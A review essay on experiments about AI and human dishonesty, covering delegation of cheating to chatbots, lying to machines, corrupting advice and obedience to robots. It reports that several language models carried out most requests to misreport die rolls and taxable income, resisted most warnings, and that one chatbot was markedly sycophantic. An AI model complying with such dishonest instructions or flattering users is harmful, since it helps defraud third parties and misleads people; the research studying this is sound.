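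Participants knew that the computer copied the choices of people from earlier sessions. It decided on behalf of another participant, who received the money. A computer partner was therefore as predictable as a human one, and the financial consequences were the same with either.

People made the selfish choice least often when alone, more often with the computer and most often with another person, but none of these differences was significant. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more, so it can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Guilt didn't differ significantly either.

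People felt less responsible for the outcome when they shared the decision. On a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings were about 14 points lower with a human partner than alone, and about 16 points lower with a computer. Burke found a similar pattern for felt control, which dropped by about the same amount whether participants thought their partner was a student or a computer.

Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, reported that the type of partner in this experiment strongly affected felt responsibility, but Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) reported no such effect in the journal version. The choice of measure may explain the change. In the 2018 figures, people felt about 19 points more responsible for the other decision-maker's earnings when a computer decided for that person. But that person had no say in the decision, which gave people more reason to feel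 responsible for them, whatever people think of computers.

### Who carries out the request

People and machines differed much more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as go-betweens in the die-roll task and gave each of them four of the principals' instructions to carry out. GPT-4 received the same instructions. Neither the people nor the model was told whether an instruction was meant for a human or a machine.

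When principals asked for honesty, people and GPT-4 almost always complied. When they asked for full cheating, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck Society's press release on the research, *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. In the tax task, with another 869 people as go-betweens, the rates were 26% for people and 61% for the model. The pattern held when each followed instructions written for the other, so the wording can't explain the difference.

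Köbis and colleagues suggest that people pay a moral cost when they cheat for someone else, and a machine doesn't. That seems likely, but the details of the tax task complicate it. These are the responses when principals wanted none of their income declared:

| Go-between | Declared all of it | Declared some | Declared none |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

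GPT-4 and people declared the full income equally often, in 35% of cases. In the rest, the model usually did exactly what the principal wanted, while people usually cheated only partway. Some of these people may have been trying to satisfy everyone, since declaring a little still gives the Red Cross something.

In the die-roll task, by contrast, many people reported honestly when told to cheat fully. Refusing cost them very little. They were paid for only one of their four instructions, drawn at random, and earned 5 cents for each report that matched what the principal wanted. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so someone who reported honestly when asked for ten sixes missed eight matches. That would cost 40 cents if the instruction was drawn, or 10 cents on average.

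The go-betweens in these experiments were anonymous, would never meet the principal and had no further work to lose. An employee who refuses to falsify a report may lose much more. The refusal rates are good evidence that many people dislike cheating for a stranger, but they probably overstate how often people would refuse an employer.

Principals can also avoid go-betweens who are likely to refuse. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed principals how people and machines had reported die rolls in the past, then let them pick one to report on their behalf. Principals preferred dishonest go-betweens, whether human or machine, which is consistent with the hiring experiments. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

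This result is the clearest sign that principals treat the two differently, and it appeared in a task where nobody had to put a dishonest request into words. Principals may feel less discomfort about using a dishonest machine than a dishonest person. But they might also reasonably expect a machine that has always reported sixes to keep doing so, and expect a person to be less consistent. In that case, someone who cared only about money would also choose the machine.

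### Telling the model not to

Köbis and colleagues repeated the die-roll test with three newer models. When given no warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. The rates were lower in the tax task, but every model still complied more than half the time.

The researchers then added one of three warnings. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The second said that inaccurate reporting in this task is dishonest, and the third flatly prohibited inaccurate reporting. They put the warning either in the *system prompt* (the standing instructions that a company gives a model, which users don't normally see) or at the end of the principal's message.

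In the die-roll task, any of the six combinations made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models became mostly honest only when the principal's message ended with the flat prohibition, and kept cheating in most cases with the other five combinations. Ending the message with the flat prohibition also worked best in the tax task, where milder warnings in the same position worked well for every model except Llama.

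Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because a company would have to write a separate prohibition for every task in which its users might cheat. Software can easily add a prohibition to a user's message, but it is hard to predict which tasks will need one, especially when people use the assistant for everything. Users who want to cheat have no reason to add it themselves.

They also suggest that the newer models may have resisted the warnings because their developers trained them harder to please users. The experiment doesn't test this, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

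All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. How often current models would carry out the same instructions is an open question. Köbis and colleagues have made their materials and data public, so anyone could find out fairly easily by giving the same instructions to a newer model. The answer matters more than the equivalent answer about people, because a developer can change how a model responds to dishonest requests, and the change applies to everyone who uses that model.

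### Nobody on the other end

Another possible difference between people and machines is that a person can think badly of you. In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche tested this by varying who or what received a report. Students at home flipped a coin ten times and earned 2 Swiss francs, about $2, for each flip they reported as a win. No one could check the flips, so liars could not be caught. Some students reported to a researcher over Skype, by voice or by text, and others reported to an online form or to an automated system that played recordings of the researchers' voices. The calls had no video, and everyone used the same wording.

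An honest group should report about 50% wins. If a group reports 54%, its members must have reported about 8% of their losing flips as wins, assuming nobody reported a win as a loss.

| Reported to | Flips reported as wins | Losing flips misreported |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by voice | About 54% | 7.6% |
| A person, by text | 55.9% | About 12% |
| Recorded voice | 60.1% | About 20% |
| Online form | About 62% | 23.4% |

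A human voice made no difference unless participants were dealing with an actual person. The University of Michigan School of Information, where Cohn works, summarized the results as 9% of participants cheating with a person and 22% with a machine. But the experiment can't show how many participants cheated, because a few people lying a lot could produce the same average as many people lying a little.

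The size of the lies supports the idea that people were protecting their image. Students were nearly three times as likely to report eight or more wins to a machine as to a person, but about equally likely to report six or seven. Six wins doesn't look suspicious, so claiming it is less embarrassing. In a separate survey, people said they would care less about what others thought of them when reporting to a machine.

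In a second experiment, students first completed the task under identical conditions and then chose how to report another round of flips. About half chose the call and half the form, but students who had claimed more wins in the first round were more likely to choose the form, by about 4 percentage points per extra win. Someone who claimed nine wins would be about 16 points more likely to choose it than someone who claimed five. This is better evidence that people seek out a machine in order to cheat than the delegation experiments provide, since people in those experiments were no more likely to delegate when the interface was vaguer.

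In these experiments, however, people lied to the machine rather than through it. The lack of an audience can't explain why people cheated more when they delegated reporting their die rolls, because those who reported for themselves also typed their numbers into a computer with nobody there, and about 95% of them were honest.

The lack of a live listener might explain why people requested as much cheating from a person as from a chatbot. In both cases they typed instructions into a survey page, and the person was a stranger who would read them later. An office manager who wants an assistant to alter a figure may have to ask in person. If having a live listener restrains people, replacing that assistant with software could lead to many more dishonest requests than the comparison by Köbis and colleagues suggests.

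The shock experiments by Caspar and colleagues count somewhat against this, because participants gave a person and a robot almost the same number of orders to deliver shocks. But the rules of the experiment allowed those orders, so giving them may have been less embarrassing than asking someone to lie. A proper test would have principals give dishonest instructions to a person over a live call, and to a machine over what seems to be the same kind of call.

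### How much the machine adds

For written requests, most of the measured difference between human and machine go-betweens comes from how they respond to the request. In the die-roll task, about 14% of instructions asked for full cheating, whether the principal was writing to a person or a chatbot, which would be about 140 requests in 1,000 delegated tasks. At the rates Köbis and colleagues measured, people would carry out about 59 of these in full and GPT-4 about 131. For the tax task, the same calculation gives about 27 for people and 64 for GPT-4.

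The principal's own loss of honesty seems to be more an effect of delegating in general than of using a machine. In one task, people asked for about as much cheating from a person as from a machine, and in the other they asked for only slightly less from the person. The older experiments also found selfishness and blame-shifting when the go-between was human. A simple machine may even be a poorer excuse than a person, judging by the results with the computerised die.

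The dial is harder to classify, because nobody seems to have tried it with a human go-between. Köbis and colleagues argue that machines allow more kinds of interface than people do, including some that encourage cheating more than ordinary language does. But companies also give sales staff targets and let them choose the methods, which is much like turning a dial towards profit. An experiment could pass each principal's setting to a person, who would then decide which rolls to report. If principals set the dial as high for a person as for a program, most of the cheating would be due to vague goals rather than machines. They might set it higher for a person, who could take the blame for choosing to lie.

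Machines could also increase wrongdoing because people delegate more when it is cheap and easy. But participants in the laboratory showed little enthusiasm for delegating to machines. After trying all three ways of doing the task, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people had to hand over a decision that affected someone else, and 73% chose a person over a computer program that behaved the same way.

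But reporting ten die rolls takes about a minute, and people have much more to gain by handing over a tax return or a month of invoices. A written request to a model may also leave a record, which could discourage some people from asking it to cheat. If software doubled both the number of tasks people delegate and the share of dishonest requests that go-betweens carry out, the number carried out would quadruple, even if people were no more likely to make a dishonest request on any given task.

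## Do people cheat more when a machine suggests it?

People who cheat by using a dial start the cheating themselves, but in other experiments the machine suggests a lie and the person decides whether to tell it.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether a suggestion to cheat makes people less honest, and whether it matters if a machine wrote the suggestion. People were free to ignore it.

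### Advice for and against lying

The researchers first recruited 367 people online to write advice for strangers who would later roll a die and report the result for money. Some writers had to argue for honesty and could earn £3 if a reader reported the true roll. The others had to argue for dishonesty and could earn £3 if a reader reported a six. All writers had to write at least 50 words without naming any number or mentioning the money they could earn.

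The researchers produced the machine's advice by training GPT-J, an open-source language model with 6 billion parameters, separately on the honest and the dishonest texts. Two people who knew nothing about the experiment's conditions checked samples of human and machine advice for coherence and clarity. The researchers then randomly selected 80 of the texts that passed, 20 each of honest human, dishonest human, honest machine and dishonest machine advice. One of the dishonest machine texts included the advice to "go for the gold and report the highest number possible".

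Another 1,817 people then rolled a die in private and reported the result once. Each point reported was worth 50p, up to £3 for a six, but the researchers paid only one participant in ten. Someone who rolled a one and reported a six therefore gained 25p on average.

There were nine groups of about 200 people each. Participants in eight groups read one piece of advice before reporting, and the ninth group got no advice. The advice was either honest or dishonest, and came from either a person or GPT-J. Four of the eight groups were told the source, while the other four were told only that it was equally likely to be a person or GPT-J.

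### Only the dishonest advice worked

These are the results for the group without advice and for those who weren't told who had written theirs:

| Advice | Average report | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| *Expected if nobody lied* | *3.50* | *16.7%* |

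Dishonest advice from AI raised the average report by about 15%. Nobody could know how many more people lied, because the die rolls were private. The increase is easier to interpret against the most that people could have claimed. If everyone had reported a six, the average would have been 2.5 points above the average for honest reports. People without advice claimed about 19% of those 2.5 points, and people with dishonest advice from AI claimed about 44%.

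Most people still didn't fully follow the machine's dishonest advice. Assuming everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 19% of those who rolled a lower number claimed a six after reading the advice, compared with about 5% of those who read no advice.

Honest advice made no measurable difference, but it could still have reduced lying by a useful amount. Across all four groups that received it, the estimated effect is close to zero, but the margin of error includes a fall of about a quarter of a point, which would be half of the lying that took place without advice.

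Human and AI advice had almost the same effect on the average report. More people claimed a six after dishonest advice from a person than from AI, but chance could explain that gap. Disclosing whether a person or an AI had written the advice didn't make reports more honest, and the average after dishonest AI advice was 4.61 when participants knew its source and 4.59 when they didn't. Many governments want AI systems to be identified as AI, but Leib and colleagues conclude that disclosure alone won't protect people from corrupting advice.

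To test whether the results depended on paying the dishonest writers only for sixes, four further groups were run in which writers earned whatever their readers earned. Of the texts drawn for this test, 16 of the 20 human ones and 11 of the 20 machine ones recommended lying. The average report rose in all four groups, although the rise in one could have been chance.

The experiment may be a poor guide to how persuasive a current model would be. GPT-J is very weak by the standards of late 2026, and participants read a short text that they couldn't reply to. A newer model might produce much better arguments, or refuse to recommend lying at all. The researchers also introduced every text with the words "to help you with your decision". Some participants may have taken this as a sign that the researchers didn't mind lying, whoever had written the advice. That would help explain why the source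 made no difference.

### Responsibility and guilt

After reporting, participants divided responsibility between themselves and their adviser on a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was). Those who knew whether their advice came from an AI or a person kept most of the responsibility for themselves, and gave about as much to an AI (28 on average) as to a person (27).

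Participants whose ratings showed they had handed over more responsibility did not report higher numbers, as they should have if people lie because advice lets them hand over responsibility. Nor did participants clearly hand over more responsibility after dishonest advice than after honest advice. These ratings are the closest the advice experiments come to testing whether feeling less responsible leads people to cheat, and they don't support that idea. The test is weak, though, because participants gave the ratings only after they had reported their numbers.

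In the appendix to *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, guilt, also out of 100, averaged 8 without advice, 4 after honest advice and 11 after dishonest advice. The rise from 8 to 11 was borderline statistically significant. An excuse ought to lower guilt, but the rise is not clear evidence that people didn't use the advice as an excuse, because the group with dishonest advice also had more lies to feel guilty about. Comparing the guilt of liars with and without advice would be fairer, but that is impossible because nobody knows who lied.

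### Persuasion, excuse or example

Dishonest advice could work in at least three ways. It could persuade people that lying is all right in this case. It could give them an excuse for something they already wanted to do. Or it could suggest that lying is normal, since somebody recommends it so openly. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Comparison | If advice persuades | If advice excuses | If advice shows what is normal |
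|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest advice | Both work | Only dishonest advice works | Both work |
| Advice with and without reasons | Reasons help | Reasons matter little | Reasons matter little |
| Advice to report too low a number | Some people follow it | Almost nobody follows it | Some people follow it |

The failure of honest advice is the best evidence that people wanted an excuse. However, participants already knew they were supposed to report what they rolled, so they learned nothing new from honest advice and it had little chance of persuading them. By contrast, one of the dishonest texts said that no one would know, which might have encouraged a reader who was only afraid of getting caught. Some of the honest texts said that the computer could see the roll, but people who had just rolled in private had good reason to doubt it.

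There is also some evidence that advice changes what people see as normal. Participants rated how common, justifiable and appropriate it was to report a higher number than the die showed. Compared with no advice, honest advice changed none of these ratings, while dishonest advice from an undisclosed AI raised the rating for common from 66 to 75 out of 100, justifiable from 29 to 41, and appropriate from 25 to 34.

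People who rated lying as more common or more justifiable reported higher numbers. When the researchers allowed for these ratings, the effect of dishonest advice shrank by about a third, from 0.59 points to 0.40. But Leib and colleagues warn that participants may have decided to lie first and adjusted their opinions afterwards, perhaps to excuse the lie.

People may take advice as evidence of what others do, and this fits the equal effect of human and machine advice as well as the other explanations do. A language model learns from the writing of many people, so its advice might seem to reflect what most of them think. That could make up for a person being better placed to know what others do.

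A cleaner test would have people who aren't playing read the advice, then pay them for correctly guessing how many players lied. They have no lies of their own to excuse, so if dishonest advice raised their guesses, it would have changed what they believe about others.

### Advice with and without reasons

Experiments on moral dilemmas test persuasion more directly, because researchers can present advice with or without an argument for it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person. Some saw its argument and others only its conclusion. The researchers attributed the answer either to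 ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

The analysis covered 1,269 people. The figures show how many thought it right to push:

| Adviser and advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, but the reasons given for it made no difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a moral dilemma is unpleasant to think about and that any advice offers an easy way out. This would be a fourth explanation, but it applies less well to the die task, where everyone knows what honesty requires and the only difficulty is the temptation.

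The effect may also be smaller than these figures, because the researchers counted only people who could later identify both the advice and the adviser. This excluded the least attentive participants.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, reached a different conclusion about reasons. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. Their 165 participants considered 18 moral dilemmas, and on 12 of these, three groups heard answers that went against common moral opinion. One group heard them from six actors posing as participants on a video call. The other two heard them from an AI, which gave one group only the answers and the other a sentence or two of moral reasoning as well. A control group heard nobody else's answers.

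A member of the research team played recordings in a robotic voice, which participants believed came from an autonomous system. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so agreeing with a shocking answer had no consequences for anyone.

Venerina and colleagues scored how far participants' answers were from a set of reference answers, and treated a lower score as more conformity. The average was 1.56 with the bare AI, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.12 with the human group. The AI clearly had more influence when it gave reasons, and the remaining difference between it and the human group could be due to chance. But with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The human group also gave no reasons, so nobody knows how a human group that did would have compared.

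The scoring is also hard to interpret. The reference answers came from the control group, which nobody had tried to influence, so answers close to them should normally indicate resistance to the pressure. The scores make sense as a measure of conformity only if the researchers first reversed the reference answers, and the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

A second result doesn't depend on that score. After answering aloud, participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and under 1% for the AI that gave none. People had often agreed with the human group aloud but not in private. If the AI's arguments did change people's answers, they changed the private ones too. This matters for cheating because people usually type a false number when nobody is watching.

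Interviews suggest that people who had heard the AI's reasons still felt the decision was theirs. One person said the AI had made an answer clearer, but that the choice was their own. These remarks are only illustrations, but they fit the die-roll result that people accept most of the responsibility after taking advice.

Reasons may have mattered only in the conformity experiment because of the answers the AI gave. Participants in the bridge experiment read one answer, which many thoughtful people would defend, while those in the conformity experiment heard a series of unpopular ones. Several who heard these answers without reasons decided that the AI was "soulless" or badly trained, and ignored it. Reasons may have kept the AI credible, even if they weren't what convinced people in each case. The bridge experiment deserves more weight because it was far larger and its measure was much simpler.

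### Advice that goes with the grain

Wolff's (2026) University of Regensburg dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, reports four further studies of moral advice, none of which found a meaningful difference between AI and human advisers. Together with the other experiments, these studies make it fairly safe to say that people don't discount a moral suggestion just because it came from a machine. However, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) mentions experiments by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice made people behave more generously than AI advice did.

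In the first Regensburg study, 1,168 people considered nine dilemmas. They received no advice, advice to keep to a moral rule such as not killing, or advice to do whatever had the best outcome. Advice to keep to the rule reliably led more people to do so, while advice to break it for a better outcome had little effect. In the die task, by contrast, only advice to break the rule worked.

The obvious difference between the two experiments is money. Lying about the die pays, so many people are already inclined to do it, whereas most people dislike breaking a moral rule in an imaginary case where they gain nothing. In both experiments, advice had the most effect when it recommended what people already leaned towards. This supports a broad form of the excuse explanation, in which people welcome advice that agrees with them and mostly ignore the rest.

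But advice can also lead people to choose against their inclinations. Most people think it wrong to push the stranger off the bridge, yet around three-quarters approved of it when advised to. In the last Regensburg study, participants decided first and received advice afterwards. They changed their minds far more often when the advice opposed their first answer, especially in everyday dilemmas. Wanting an excuse can't easily explain why people would abandon an answer they had just given, at least when the choice is hypothetical and they gain nothing by changing it.

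Wolff found that people were more likely to revise a decision when they thought the advice was helpful. When an AI and a human adviser disagreed, participants again went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. In the first study, advice also made the hardest dilemmas feel easier. It slightly lowered people's sense of responsibility in the less serious dilemmas, but apparently not in the most serious ones.

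### When the machine has already done it

A machine can also start wrongdoing without recommending anything, by making a bad decision that a person could correct. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran online experiments in which either a person or a machine made a decision that could then be corrected. When people made the decision, they decided in much the same way whether a machine or another person could correct it. When a machine made the decision and people could correct it, they took advantage of its bad decisions instead of correcting them.

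No argument persuaded these people, so this result favours the excuse explanation. The machine had already done the wrong thing, and they only had to leave it alone. Inertia may also have played a part, as it did when people in the dictator game stayed ignorant by default.

The finding casts doubt on the popular safeguard of having a human check an AI system's decisions. Krügel and colleagues argue for reversing the roles, so that a human decides and the machine checks. Reviewers who don't profit from the machine's mistakes might do better than their participants did, but many reviewers work for the company that does profit.

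### Talking to a live chatbot

People now usually get advice from AI in a conversation, where they can argue back. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, whether the chatbot argued for strictness or leniency. Conversations with a control chatbot did not change their judgements.

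The shift was larger two weeks later. People looking for an excuse need it only when they act, so a lasting change in both directions looks much more like persuasion. However, the sample was small, and the experiment measured opinions, not conduct. Participants' views on how severely people should be punished didn't shift.

Maier and colleagues did measure conduct, by entering people in a lottery for £97 and asking how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, participants chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, chatted with another person or received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

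Participants found the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. It was also more *sycophantic*, or inclined to agree with what people already thought, and affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

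If people used an agreeable chatbot as an excuse to be selfish, donations should have been lower with the AI. They were about 15% lower than with no advice, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether the drop was real. The AI encouraged people to be generous. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, well above what participants typically gave. Like the honest advice about the die, this encouragement doesn't seem to have had much effect.

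Neither of these chatbots encouraged anyone to lie for money, so we don't yet know whether a conversation with a current model would increase cheating more than GPT-J's fixed texts did. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants discussed a decision with a chatbot before making it, and one version of the chatbot was instructed to help them feel confident in whatever they were leaning towards. An experiment on cheating could use the same instruction to help distinguish persuading people to lie from giving them an excuse to do so.

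An experiment could use the die task to compare an agreeable chatbot like that with one that argues for lying. If people only want an excuse, the agreeable chatbot should be enough for those tempted to lie, and the argument should rarely sway anyone else. If advice persuades, the argument should also win over people who had meant to be honest. Few people would tell a researcher's chatbot that they planned to lie, so a round of private reports before any advice, like the first round of coin flips that Maréchal and colleagues used, would better indicate who was tempted.

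## Do people obey a machine that orders them to do wrong?

Dishonest advice worked about equally well whether it came from a person or an AI. The same might not be true of orders, because refusing an order means defying whoever gave it, while ignoring advice does not. Some researchers find that people obey a machine about as readily as they obey a person in the same role. Others find less obedience to machines, and think the reason is that a machine seems to have no mind.

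### A robot in the experimenter's place

Stanley Milgram began the best-known experiments on obedience at Yale University in the early 1960s. Participants thought they were helping with research on learning. Each played a "teacher" who was told to give a "learner" an electric shock after every wrong answer, each stronger than the last. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. When the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged them on with increasingly firm prompts. In one version, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest level, 450 volts, according to the British Psychological Society.

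Other versions gave very different results. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants continued to the maximum shock. Obedience depended partly on how directive and legitimate the experimenter was, and on the distance between the experimenter and the teacher.

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) compared obedience to a humanoid robot with obedience to a professor. Twenty people took orders from the robot and twenty from the professor, in a shortened procedure with ten buttons that stops at 150 volts for ethical reasons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 90% of each group pressed all ten buttons. The two people who defied the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who defied the robot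 both stopped at button 8.

This experiment is good evidence that most people will give what they believe are painful shocks when a robot tells them to, at least in a university experiment. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 70%. But it is poor evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor. In each group 18 of 20 people obeyed, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 21 percentage points either way. If 90% of people would obey the professor, these results are consistent with as few as 69% obeying the robot.

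The procedure may also have been too mild to reveal a difference. The British Psychological Society also describes an earlier Polish replication with a human experimenter, in which 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons too. The tenth button is only a third of the way to Milgram's maximum. If few participants badly want to stop by then, even a weak authority can get most of them to continue.

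Psychologists disagree about why Milgram's participants kept obeying, and their explanations lead to different predictions about robots. According to one theory, participants had to choose between hurting the learner and upsetting the experimenter. Few people worry about upsetting a robot, so they should find it easier to refuse one. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue instead that participants identified with science and wanted to help it. In that case, a robot running a scientific experiment should be obeyed almost as often as a professor.

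Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that only the last of Milgram's prompts was a direct order, and that nobody who heard it continued. This supports Reicher and Haslam. The subjects who seemed to obey may therefore have been cooperating with the research, and the Polish participants, too, may have been cooperating with a university more than obeying a robot.

### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

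In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) ran a much larger test with 977 people in the United States. Each participant saw 20 coins worth 10 cents each. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, before pressing the button. Following the rule cost $1.20 out of $2, though participants didn't know the exact cost beforehand. The task determined the bonus for only about one participant in four.

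About half of the participants read that the rule came from ChatGPT, and the rest read that it came from another user of the recruitment website. Nobody enforced the rule, and participants had to answer questions to show that they understood the payments. Even so, 64.3% followed the rule from ChatGPT and 63.9% followed the one from a person. The 95% confidence interval for this difference extends about 6 percentage points either way, so a large difference is very unlikely.

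But neither breaking nor following the rule harmed anybody. Someone who gives up a dollar because ChatGPT chose a silly rule might still refuse to take a dollar from another person. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if the rule had moral consequences or affected the rule setter.

It's also doubtful whether the task measures anyone's authority. In related work, Suri and colleagues found that participants followed a rule about as often whether it came from the experimenter, a supporter of their own political party, a political opponent or an anonymous stranger. So people could follow ChatGPT's rule as often as a person's even if ChatGPT has no authority.

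Participants' other answers suggest that they cared more about the rule, and about what others thought, than about who had set it. Just over a third said they would follow the rule no matter how few people disapproved of breaking it. The share willing to follow it rose from about 44% for both ChatGPT's rule and the person's when hardly anyone disapproved to 74% for ChatGPT's and 80% for the person's when nearly everyone did. Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to other users of the website (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but this made no difference to how many followed the rule when the coins were vanishing.

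### Supervisors without a mind

People were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one in four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, reported in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023). The fourth experiment, which gave participants a financial incentive, confirmed the difference. The size of the difference depended partly on participants' age and their general tendency to comply without dissent.

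Lanz and colleagues explain the difference by *perceived mind*, or how much people believe something can think and feel. *From doubt to trust*, a study of employees and AI teammates, distinguishes the ability to plan, remember and communicate from the ability to experience things like pain, fear and embarrassment. People tend to credit AI with a lot of planning ability but little ability to feel. They may think an AI supervisor is competent to organise their work without thinking they ought to respect its wishes.

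In the first experiment, perceived mind helped account for the difference in obedience. This doesn't establish that perceived mind affected obedience, since people who dislike taking orders from a machine may also be quicker to deny that it has a mind. Lanz and colleagues therefore varied perceived mind directly, comparing two AI supervisors in one experiment and two human supervisors in another. This is a better test because neither comparison involves the other differences between a person and a machine.

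People resist an AI's recommendations even when it recommends something plainly good (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024, *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*). In six experiments, 1,642 people imagined working for a company where a human or an AI supervisor encouraged them to volunteer, donate or walk for charity. People might also refuse an AI's unethical instructions because they don't trust a machine on moral questions, but if that were the whole explanation, they should have less trouble with good recommendations.

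In one experiment, participants first stated how many hours a year they would spend on environmental volunteering. They then read an email from their supervisor, either a human or an algorithm, recommending 416 hours, and gave a final number. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the recommendation, so someone who went from 100 hours to 258 had moved halfway and scored 0.5. The average score was 0.67 with the human supervisor and 0.34 with the algorithm. In the walking experiment, it was 0.64 with the human and 0.45 with the AI.

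The volunteering result is fragile. It was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for participants' age, gender, and knowledge of AI. The scoring also exaggerates small changes by people whose first answer was close to the recommendation. Someone who began at 400 hours and dropped to 368 would score −2, which suggests a large move away from the advice. The six experiments are more convincing together, because people followed the human more than the machine in all of them.

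Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people being less afraid of an AI supervisor's judgment. This fits the perceived-mind explanation, since something without a mind can't think badly of anyone. People also complied more when the AI seemed more human, or when they were inclined to see human qualities in machines. In the coin-flip experiments, by contrast, not having a person to judge them made students lie more. A machine in charge may therefore be less effective than a person at getting people to behave either well or badly.

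### Renaming files for a robot

People also obeyed a robot less than a person in a laboratory experiment, where a supervisor is harder to defy than in an imagined scenario. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), participants changed the extensions of computer files while either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot, supervised. If a participant stopped for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to continue. About 75% obeyed the person and 63% obeyed the robot.

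Participants also did less work for the robot. SWPS University, where the researchers ran the experiment, reports that participants renamed an average of 355 files under the person and 224 under the robot. It also reports that they took an average of 23 seconds per file under the person and 82 under the robot, but these times probably overstate the difference. Renaming 224 files at 82 seconds each would take more than five hours. A few people who almost stopped working probably raised the average, so the number of files is a better guide.

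The shock experiment could have missed a difference in obedience as large as 21 points, so its result is compatible with the 12-point difference in the other Polish study, which had mostly the same researchers. An experiment would need around 230 people per group to detect a 12-point difference reliably.

Earlier experiments with the same kind of task found larger differences. In 2013, Cormier and colleagues gave participants batches of files that grew from 10 to 5,000. 86% of participants obeyed a human experimenter, and 46% obeyed a small humanoid robot. In later work, 38% obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50% obeyed a machine that looked like a computer server, which suggests that a humanlike body doesn't add much authority.

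In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) gave people a different dull task, searching blurry radar images for hostile targets. Civilians kept going for an average of 21.5 minutes when a human coach encouraged them to continue, but for less than 10 when a robot did. Military cadets, though training for a career that involves following orders, also gave up much sooner with the robots, lasting between about 8 and 11 minutes compared with 27.6 with the human.

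### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people had to do and whether obeying could hurt anyone:

| Experiment | What obeying involved | Harm to others | Obeyed the machine | Obeyed the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving shocks | Participants believed so | 90% | 90% |
| Suri and colleagues | Losing money by waiting | No | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files | No | 46% | 86% |
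| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | No | 63% | 75% |
| Lanz and colleagues | Following unethical instructions | Yes, or a breach of ethics | Less | More |

Harm to others can't by itself explain when people obey a machine less than a person. People obeyed the machine as much as the person in one harmful task and one harmless task, and obeyed it less in other tasks of both kinds.

A robot's physical presence has some effect on obedience. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people were more likely to follow a robot's odd instruction to throw a book in the bin when the robot was in the room than when it was on video. But the robots that supervised dull tasks were also in the room, and people obeyed them less than they obeyed a human. People obeyed ChatGPT, which has no body, as much as they obeyed a human.

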